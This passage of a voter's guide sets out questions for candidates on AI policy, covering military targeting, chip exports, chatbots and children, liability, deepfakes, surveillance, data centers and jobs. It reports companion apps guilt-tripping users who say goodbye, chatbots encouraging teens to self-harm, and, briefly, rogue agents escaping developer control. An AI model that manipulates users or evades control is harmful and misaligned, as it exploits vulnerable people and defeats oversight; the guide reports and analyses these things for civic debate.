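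The pace matters too. An officer who gets a new target every ten seconds sees 360 an hour. If the machine is wrong about one target in 20, 18 of those are mistakes. An officer who catches a third of the mistakes still approves 12 attacks on the wrong target every hour.

For decades warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might not react in time. A candidate could accept those guns and still require human approval for any attack on people. Congress could also ask the Pentagon how often officers reject targets the machine proposes. If they approved a thousand in a row, a review of the strikes would show whether the machine is excellent or the officers are not checking.

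### Four questions on national security

"Selling AI chips to China earns money for American companies and may keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Refusing to sell them may keep Chinese AI models further behind American ones. Which chips, if any, would you let Nvidia sell in China? Would you let Chinese companies rent the others in Malaysian data centers?"

A good answer sets a specific limit on sales, such as allowing only chips at least two generations old, and either applies it to rented chips or explains why not. A candidate who would sell no chips should say how they would respond if China began to make comparable ones. Saying "We have to crack down on smuggling" doesn't answer the question, even though it's true.

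An interviewer can test support for a treaty by asking about what the United States would have to give up: "If China let our inspectors count the chips in its largest data centers, would you let Chinese inspectors count ours, so that both countries could limit the training of more powerful AI?" Supporters should say what the inspectors would not be allowed to see and what the United States would do if it caught China cheating. Opponents can fairly say that protecting American secrets matters more than limiting AI training, but they could still name a smaller agreement they would accept, such as a hotline for AI accidents. "You can't trust China" is an incomplete answer, because the inspections would check whether China was complying.

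"If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that an AI system selected, is that enough human control? Should Congress set the standard in law?"

The best candidates will ask what the officer knows, whether the target is a person or a missile, and what happens if the officer does nothing. Someone who would leave the matter to the Pentagon should say whether they would be comfortable if the next defense secretary came from the other party and changed the policy overnight. The follow-up question is about the other use Anthropic refused: "Should the Pentagon need a warrant before it uses AI to search records about millions of Americans?"

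"What should the government require AI companies to do to keep foreign rivals from copying their models?"

An AI model can be copied in two ways. A thief can steal its weights and get the whole model, or a rival can ask it millions of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distillation through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If the accusation is true, that averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account could have looked like an ordinary busy customer.

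Informative answers to the question distinguish theft of a model's weights from distillation. Companies can guard weights like military secrets, though this slows their own staff's work. To prevent distillation, they would have to check who their customers are, which reduces privacy and sales. A candidate who opposes AI rules because of China should find rules against theft and distillation the easiest to support, because a lead is worth much less if a rival can copy it.

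### What a candidate can decline to answer

Some of this information is secret for good reason. A senator with access to classified information can fairly refuse to say what spies have learned about a Chinese laboratory, how a particular weapon chooses targets, or what score on the government's hacking tests makes a model a "covered frontier model" under the June order. Disclosing it can be a crime.

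Most challengers have never seen classified material about AI, so they can't cite it as a reason not to answer. Candidates who have seen it can still say what they think the law should be. They may fairly decline to discuss "How good are the Chinese army's AI agents?", but they can give a number when asked "How far ahead would the United States have to be before you accepted three months of testing?" Senators who say that secret evidence changed their mind can tell voters which way their view changed.

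## Everyday harms: children, deception, surveillance and data centers

Candidates can't cite secrecy as a reason not to discuss everyday harms, because voters encounter these harms on their children's phones, in job applications and on electricity bills. No candidate favors fraud or chatbots that hurt teenagers, so a useful question has to be about a particular rule and its drawbacks.

### Children and chatbots

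A companion app is a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Its maker earns money from ads, subscriptions and extras, so it usually earns more when people keep talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for a few turns and say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app answered with guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint of something the user would miss, or similar pressure. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

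The fourteenfold effect is the largest, and its baseline is low because most people do little after saying goodbye. The experiments also tested only adults, but many teenagers use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 Pew survey that found 64% of teenagers had tried one and 28% used one daily.

It is less clear whether prolonged use does harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) handles the first problem better, because it describes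 an experiment in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

But a three-week experiment on 183 people can't rule out a rare and terrible harm, which is what the lawsuits are about. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests so far. Chatbots have become much better at recognizing blunt statements about suicide, but they often miss hints that a teenager spreads over several messages. Companion apps tend to do worse than general chatbots. In one test, researchers posed as a 13-year-old who was self-harming and got harmful replies 44% of the time. Nobody has followed real young users over time to see whether chatbots raise or lower their risk of suicide.

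In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Some may have counted conversations that only mentioned self-harm. But even if only one report in ten is accurate, chatbots would have encouraged hundreds of thousands of young people nationwide to harm themselves.

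New York's legislature voted in June to ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, 2026, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*). In August a US Senate committee unanimously approved a package that would create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. It would also require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, a duty missing from the version the House passed in June (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). A candidate who supports "a chatbot safety law" should say which chatbots it covers, because technology companies have been trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

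Rules for children require a company to know which users are children. If it checks everyone, adults have to show an ID or scan their faces before they can ask a chatbot about a rash or a divorce, and anyone who breaks into the company's records gets the IDs. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a "child flag" that a parent would set once on a phone and apps would read. This collects far less information, but it doesn't protect children whose parents never set the flag. Some civil libertarians also dislike rules that put parents in charge. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) opposes a federal bill that would do so.

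Age checks also can't catch emotional reliance, and neither can content filters, according to *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of what parents and teenagers write online about companion apps. Rules about how the apps are designed might do more. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code already restricts nudges that keep children online longer, as *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) notes. If lawmakers banned companion apps from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, and the ban covered all ages, nobody would have to show an ID.

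An interviewer could ask a candidate, "Would you make chatbot companies check every user's age if that meant adults had to show an ID or scan their faces?" Supporters should say who would keep the data and for how long. Opponents should say how else a company would protect a 13-year-old, or which chatbot designs they would ban for everybody. "Parents need better tools" is a partial answer, so the interviewer should also ask what happens to children whose parents don't use them.

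### Suing the company

Product liability law lets people sue a company whose product injured them. If a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine and he has a stroke, he generally has to prove four things to win a lawsuit.

He first has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, which is fairly easy if he was a customer but harder if he was a stranger. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

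The next issue is the defect, which lawyers often prove by pointing to a safer design that the company could have used. An engineer can retest a ladder, but a chatbot may give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and never repeat it in testing. Manipulative goodbyes are an easier case because the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested let users leave without such pressure 63% of the time, which shows that a safer design exists. Courts also have to decide whether software counts as a product. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead in 2025, but other courts don't have to agree.

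The man must then show causation, meaning that he would have kept taking his medicine if not for the chatbot. This is easier to show than with most products, because a chatbot leaves a written record of its answers. The record is less conclusive in a suicide case, since the company can argue that an earlier depression was the cause.

Finally, he has to prove damages, the losses that the company should pay for. Courts can put a figure on medical costs, but they can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in harm, its victims would recover at most a tenth, so a firm weighing the risk of lawsuits would count at most a tenth of the harm. In the webinar that Mills covered, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily similarly thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk.

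State attorneys general have found a way around some of these problems. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas filed a similar suit that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). To prove that a company misled parents, a state usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Private plaintiffs have a harder task. There are 33 coordinated cases against the company, including one by the father of a 15-year-old (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

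### Fraud and fake campaign videos

A criminal can now use a short recording of someone's voice to make that voice say anything. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent thieves about $25 million after a video call with what looked like colleagues. Single cases like this are better evidence than totals for AI fraud, because many victims never learn whether the voice on the phone was AI-generated.

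Fraud is already a crime, so the dispute is over who else should bear the loss. American banks generally have to refund money that a thief takes from an account, but not money that a customer sends after being fooled by a cloned voice. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. Banks object that refunds make customers careless and attract false claims.

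Campaigns use the same technology. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI video of Chuck Schumer speaking words he had really said to a reporter, but not on camera. That video is harder to regulate, because a ban on false statements might not cover it and a ban on all fake video would also cover satire. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech.

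Carnegie Mellon University's *Questions you should ask your candidates about GenAI* lists twelve questions about generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video. The last asks candidates to promise publicly, on the spot, not to deceive voters with it, and hardly any would refuse. Two of the others are much better. One asks who in the campaign enforces its AI rules, which is a question of fact. The other asks what the campaign will do if a group that supports it produces false material, which matters because outside groups have more freedom than a candidate to publish something nasty.

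A more specific version of the second question is, "If a group that supports you posts an AI video of your opponent saying something they never said, will you publicly ask for its removal within a day? What if the words were real and only the video was fake?" Candidates may not be able to coordinate with a super PAC, but they can criticize it in public. A candidate who answers "I condemn all disinformation" hasn't addressed the one-day deadline or the case where the words were real. A candidate who would defend a fake video of real words should say what label it needs.

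### Cameras, computers and appeals

License plate readers photograph every passing car and store the time and place, so an officer can look up where a car has been for the past month. Face recognition compares a picture with a database and returns the closest matches. If the program confuses two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, police who search a million driver's license photos will get about 100 innocent people, plus the right one if that person is in the database. In 2020, after such a search, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

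Supporters correctly reply that cameras help police find stolen cars and missing people, but cameras can still do this with limits in place. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that surveillance cameras were a subject of local ballot measures on November 3. Voters can ask a candidate for mayor or sheriff how many days police may keep records of cars that are not under suspicion, and who may search those records.

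Employers and government agencies also use software to screen people. In the best-documented American failure, which predates today's AI, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without any human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. Bias in hiring software is harder to prove, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the program assessed them. In 2025 a federal judge let older applicants sue the software company Workday together for age discrimination, which the company denies.

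The remedies in dispute are a right to an explanation and a right to appeal. American lenders already have to give their main reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who reads them may notice that the lender has the wrong salary, and an appeal lets somebody correct it. Since 2018, European law has allowed people to contest important decisions that a computer makes alone.

Appeals take staff time. If an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the agency needs 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one employee. An employer with a million applicants would need 50 employees at the same rate. So a candidate could reasonably require appeals for benefits decisions but only explanations for job applications.

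The question might be, "If a computer program denies someone unemployment benefits, should they get the reason in writing and a new decision from a person, even if everyone's payments take longer?" A good answer includes a deadline. "There should always be human oversight" is too vague, because a rushed employee, like the officer with ten seconds to approve a strike, may just trust the computer. Someone who opposes this should explain how the people in Michigan would have cleared their names without these protections.

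### Data centers and the electricity bill

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries about data centers, including electricity, water, land and noise, and the benefits supporters point to, including jobs, investment and property tax. Many data centers evaporate water to cool their computers, and cooling that saves water usually takes more electricity. The tax revenue depends on how much the state or town has already given up in tax breaks to attract the developer.

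A data center's effect on electricity bills depends mostly on who pays for the grid. Suppose 100,000 households equally share the $120 million a year that a utility's power lines and power stations cost. (Real utilities also have business customers.) A new data center will use a fifth of all the electricity, and the utility must spend another $36 million a year on upgrades to serve it.

| Arrangement | Household's monthly bill |
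|---|---|
| No data center | $100 |
| Households pay for the upgrades | $130 |
| Everyone shares all costs according to use | $104 |
| The data center pays for the upgrades, plus $12 million a year toward the existing grid | $90 |

Under the third arrangement, the data center pays $31.2 million a year but costs the utility $36 million, so households cover the remaining $4.8 million. Supporters who say that a data center can lower bills have the last arrangement in mind, but it lowers them only while the data center stays open. If the utility borrowed for 20 years and the data center closes after five, the household's bill could rise from $90 to $130.

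The example also leaves out the price of power. A developer can pay for every new line and still push up bills by competing for scarce electricity. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states, estimated that data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of guaranteeing enough power for one year. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs. Both findings can be true, because new demand can help hold down prices when the grid has spare capacity but raise them when power is scarce.

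On November 3, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also lists pollution, which Black environmental organizers have fought for years.

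The result is somewhat less sweeping than it sounds. Ohio held 21 of the contests, four of them in the town of Wilmington. By Bonatesta's count, only five of the 27 restrictions voters approved were complete bans, and nine of the 40 defeats for data centers were in nonbinding votes. Some measures set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, will require voter approval for developments above certain limits, such as 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, will require a financial guarantee from developers who want certain tax breaks.

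Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said in the webinar that parts of the country want data center development and that a national ban would be a mistake. Some of the industry's arguments have fared badly. The pollster Brent Buchanan said that when he told focus groups that data centers run GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those already work fine.

A good question is, "If a data center needs new power lines and power stations, who should pay for them, and who should pay if it closes after five years?" Most candidates will say that the developer should pay its share, which could fit either of the last two rows of the table. An informative answer includes a deposit or a minimum payment and names the office that would impose it, usually the state's utility commission. The interviewer can ask someone who opposes data centers whether they would accept one that met these conditions.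 If not, they probably object to something other than electricity bills.

### Present harm and catastrophe

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from the people AI already hurts. A company might well prefer a hearing about superintelligence to one about a teenager who died last year. Others worry instead that politicians will address harms to children first because that is easier, and leave too little time for other risks. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, told the webinar that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but that time would move quickly. He wanted product liability rules and an agency that could evaluate AI systems before their release.

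Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first claim in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about Congress, where two bills may compete for time in the same week. In 2026 the children's bills got further than the FRONTIER Act, which never left committee. Those bills may have crowded it out or just had more support.

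Some rules serve both concerns. A requirement that companies report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and an agent that escaped its developer's control. Testing before release, protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits can also address both. The eight states' complaints against OpenAI discuss rogue agents as well as children, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of agents. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

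Even under a shared reporting rule, an office that received 50,000 reports of bad medical advice might overlook a single report of an escaped agent, unless the law required it to sort reports by severity. A candidate's record on one everyday harm is a poor guide to their record on another. Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted of Ohio "the face of data centers," yet Husted had joined a Democrat that summer in sponsoring a bill to protect minors from companion chatbots (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

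Interviewers can ask a candidate who calls AI catastrophe a distraction which bill on a present harm they have sponsored or would vote for. Candidates who think chatbots and electricity costs are trivial next to extinction should say whether they would support an incident-reporting law that covered all of these risks.

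## Jobs, income and the benefits of AI

A rule that prevents harm from AI may also delay something useful, so voters should ask candidates which benefits they expect. "AI will cure cancer" is about as vague as "AI should be safe." To be precise, a candidate has to say who would gain, compared with what, and whether the government can bring the gain sooner. A benefit that will arrive at the same time whoever wins doesn't give voters a reason to choose one candidate over another.

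### Gains that a public decision can speed up

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target in the body for a drug against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design the drug. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, the 18 who got the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The trial was small, and it did not test whether AI found the drug faster than chemists would have.

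Much of the wait for a new drug comes after its discovery. Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight to test it in people. AI that halves the search time would save two years. A government that shortened testing by a quarter, perhaps by hiring more reviewers or paying for hospitals to enroll patients faster, would save as much. Candidates who promise cures from AI should therefore also explain what they would do about clinical trials.

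Waymo's driverless taxis already benefit the public. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check the count. The estimate for human drivers is easier to dispute, because people don't report every minor crash and Waymo drives mostly on city streets. The safety gain is smaller for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train.

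States decide where these cars may drive. California barred them from freeways on November 11 after several entered a construction closure. A governor who wanted the safety gain sooner could specify what Waymo must show before its cars return to freeways.

The best evidence that AI can improve a public service comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In a randomized trial with more than 105,000 women, AI picked out the low-risk scans, which then needed only one reader. With AI, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, so the number of lives saved is less certain. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so most of the reduction in work would disappear. The public decisions there are whether to approve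 the software for this use and whether Medicare should pay for it.

An interviewer can ask, "Which use of AI would you speed up, and what rule or budget would you change to do it?"

A good answer might be to fund a trial of AI screening in veterans' hospitals. "I'd get government out of the way" is incomplete unless the candidate names the rule that is in the way. Repealing a requirement to test frontier models, for instance, would not shorten a lung drug's clinical trial. A candidate who distrusts AI can still name the use they distrust least, or say which benefit they would be willing to wait for.

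### Four things that can happen to a job

People often use "AI is taking jobs" to describe several different changes. An insurance company could cause any of them by buying software to write letters to customers.

| Change | At the insurance company | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of tasks | A clerk stops writing letters and handles more complaints | Widespread, and compatible with more jobs or fewer |
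| Loss of jobs | The company dismisses the clerk | Some layoffs, but no sign of a large loss across the economy |
| Falling wages | The clerk stays for less pay | Little sign in base pay so far |
| Weaker entry-level hiring | The clerk retires and the company doesn't hire a graduate | The clearest change, though its cause is disputed |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, those with the most tasks that a language model could help with.

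Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the 40% of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. That left their employment in the more exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work instead of helping a person do it. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

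Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's clients do. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses a rival explanation, that any general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

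Other researchers have reached similar but milder conclusions. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found a link between AI exposure and employment only for younger workers, and thought the effect on overall unemployment was slight. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) found no such link, but the gap in the payroll data has widened since.

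The hiring figures in *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) are mixed. Entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. But employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. Pay may also be changing slowly. American college graduates earned about 87% more than other workers in 2022 and about 78% more in the latest data. By one estimate, the automation of tasks accounts for a little over a quarter of the decline in this gap.

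### Why the headlines disagree

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In early December, a candidate could therefore have cited new figures to argue that the job market was getting better or worse. Both figures can be right, because the government gets the job count from employers and the unemployment rate from households, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Neither figure shows whether AI played a part.

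The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the layoffs that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the total and more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A count that can grow this much in a month depends heavily on a few large announcements. Some announcements are also plans for later years, such as Procter & Gamble's intention to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

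Announced job cuts for all reasons were down 41% from the first 11 months of 2025, but more than half of the decline came from government, which had cut unusually many jobs the year before. Employers also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs, since investors would rather hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is relevant to candidates who expect AI to replace workers very soon. It compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 software developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and finished releases by 30%, and total app use did not increase.

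Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do. Someone has to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, including 35 of writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those 35 hours shrink to 12.5, but the other 65 remain. The release now takes 77.5 hours, so the team can produce about 29% more releases in the same time.

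This is a reason to doubt that a company with much faster programmers can lay off most of them. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because the working paper dates from May and newer agents may do some of the work in the other 65 hours. If customers don't want more software, a company could use even a 30% gain to employ fewer people.

A candidate whose plan deals only with layoffs may have missed the main change so far, a slump in junior hiring. The interviewer can ask, "If companies use AI instead of hiring graduates, but lay off hardly anyone, what would you do for a 23-year-old who can't get a first job?" An informative answer would offer that person practical help, such as a paid apprenticeship, and say who would pay the employer to take on a beginner. A candidate who thinks the slump will end by itself should say by when. Catrinescu predicts that junior hiring will reach its low point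 in 2027 and then recover, but this prediction comes from a model built on untested assumptions about how people acquire skill.

### What candidates offer workers

Mills reported that when the moderator of the November webinar asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo replied, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." Existing proposals depend on quite different assumptions.

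| Response | What must be true for it to work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers can learn a job that AI won't soon do | Nobody knows which jobs those are |
| Layoff reporting | Employers know when AI caused a layoff, and admit it | It misses people whom nobody hired |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers can find new jobs, at lower pay | It gives nothing to people who can't |
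| Taxes on AI profits | The profits are large and hard to move abroad | Companies may invest less in useful AI |
| Public ownership | The companies stay valuable after the public takes a share | Government profits from firms it has to regulate |
| Cash payments | The money arrives every year, in bad years too | A payment large enough to live on costs trillions |
| Growth without new programs | New jobs come quickly, and displaced workers can get them | Some people could wait for years |

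Retraining programs that screen applicants and prepare them for a particular local industry have raised earnings by more than 10% in randomized trials, but general training has often done little. AI makes it harder to choose what to learn. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they were afraid of spending years and going into debt to learn a skill that AI would then replace.

Mamo also mentioned rules about AI layoffs but admitted that they would be hard to enforce, because it is hard to tell when automation caused a job loss. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months no company answered yes. A stricter form could require companies to list the tasks software had taken over, though this would not directly help anyone. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives employers similar advice, to name the work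 AI changes.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between an old wage and a new one. If a worker who earned $80,000 takes a job at $50,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $15,000 a year for a limited time. The United States used to offer a version to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to imports, and the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner. Covering the whole gap would be more generous, but a worker whose income is topped up to $80,000 has less reason to look for a better-paid job.

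The case for relying on growth is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Payroll data show no economy-wide loss of jobs, and earlier waves of technology ended with people employed at higher real wages. But new jobs in Texas do little to help a 58-year-old clerk who is laid off in Ohio. Candidates who favor relying on growth should say whether they would keep unemployment benefits as they are if this wave of change came faster than earlier ones.

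### El-Sayed's plan for public ownership

Abdul El-Sayed combined several of these ideas in his Senate campaign. Gibbons (2026) reports in *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* that he wanted the public to own part of the industry, while his primary rivals proposed guardrails. Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) argues that public money paid for the research behind the internet and people everywhere wrote the text that AI learned from, so they should own a share of the result.

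El-Sayed would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies and pay every American an annual dividend from it. Public appointees or elected members would hold most seats on each frontier company's board. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in frontier AI. A separate tax on automation would pay for free education, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance that covers the gap between a worker's old and new pay.

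The ownership share comes from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes it as a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock to a new national fund. According to 杨, in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, the bill would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue and give the government equal representation on their boards and the power to block harmful decisions. Some firms would try hard to keep their revenue below that threshold, since reaching it would mean losing half their stock.

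Sanders put the fund's value at $7 trillion. A fund meant to last can spend roughly 4% of its value a year, which would be $280 billion. Divided among 340 million Americans, that comes to about $820 each, or $68 a month. If AI stocks fell by half, the annual payment would drop to $410. An extra 20% tax on AI profits would raise the same $280 billion only if the companies made $1.4 trillion a year in profit.

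A payment people could live on would cost much more. Giving 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than the federal government collects in individual income tax. A fund paying out 4% a year would need $81 trillion to cover that. Even $1,000 a month might be too little for someone who has lost a good salary. Nick Penniman said in the November webinar that he doubted basic income payments would be enough.

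The fund also needs cash, and stock provides cash only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares. AI companies are spending heavily on data centers and may not pay dividends for years. If the fund sold 4% of its shares each year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 33% in ten years. Under Sanders's bill, the government's board seats depend on its stock, so it could gradually lose control as the fund sells shares to make payments. El-Sayed's rule that public members hold a majority on the board would prevent that loss of control.

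Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government a reason to make sure these companies never fail. A safety office that blocked a dangerous release might also shrink everyone's dividend a year before an election. El-Sayed's October platform, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026), partly answers this by proposing an independent safety agency funded by industry fees. But it repeats his call for a pause, which would probably lower the value of the stock. He can reasonably put safety first, as long as voters understand that the dividend may be small as a result.

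A question for anyone who promises to share AI's gains is, "How much would each person get in the first year, where would the money come from, and what would you cut if AI stocks fell by half?" A good answer includes an amount and makes clear whether it would go to everyone or only to people who lost income. Opponents of such payments should say who would receive the gains instead and why they expect some of those gains to reach workers.

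### A figure for failure

Optimists and alarmists disagree about whether new jobs will appear. A jobs plan goes beyond either prediction by setting out what the government would do, for which workers and with whose money. Because a plan can fail, the last question is, "What figure would lead you to conclude that your jobs plan had failed?"

The unemployment rate is a poor test of most of these plans, since it fell in a month when employers cut jobs. A candidate could say that a retraining program will have failed if fewer than half of the people who finish it have a job in the new field a year later. For a plan to help young workers, the measure could be the 19% gap, which the Stanford researchers intend to update every month. A candidate could say, "If it's wider at the end of 2028, I was wrong." Any voter could check that, although a recession or a boom could also move the gap.

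A candidate who would rely on economic growth can use the same figure and say how wide the gap would have to get before they supported a new program. A candidate who quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years should say what they would expect to see after two years. The answer "One lost job is too many" doesn't include a figure, and no plan could prevent every job loss.

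## How to recognize an evasive or vague answer

An answer is evasive when it leaves out what the questioner asked for and the speaker doesn't admit it. For example, a candidate who is asked for a figure and replies "One lost job is too many" is on topic and may well be sincere, but has evaded the question. Most evasive answers consist of true statements that answer a different question.

### Evasions, refusals and honest gaps

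An interviewer who asks, "Would you vote to require government tests of frontier models before release?" could get any of these replies.

| Reply | What the listener gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | What the question asked for | "Yes, if the tests take less than three months." |
| Partial answer | Some of it | "I'd test any model that could help someone make a weapon." |
| Evasion | Something else, in place of an answer | "Safety has to come first, and so does American innovation." |
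| Open refusal | Notice that no answer is coming | "I won't say until I've read the bill." |
| "I don't know" | Notice that the candidate has no answer yet | "I haven't decided whether the tests are good enough." |

An open refusal or an honest "I don't know" can be more useful than a vague yes. Voters learn almost nothing about how a candidate would vote on testing from a yes to "Do you support safe AI?" A voter who mistakes that yes for a promise is worse off than one who hears "I haven't decided," because the second voter knows that calling the candidate's office may still help. People who are really undecided can usually say what they still need to find out, and by when.

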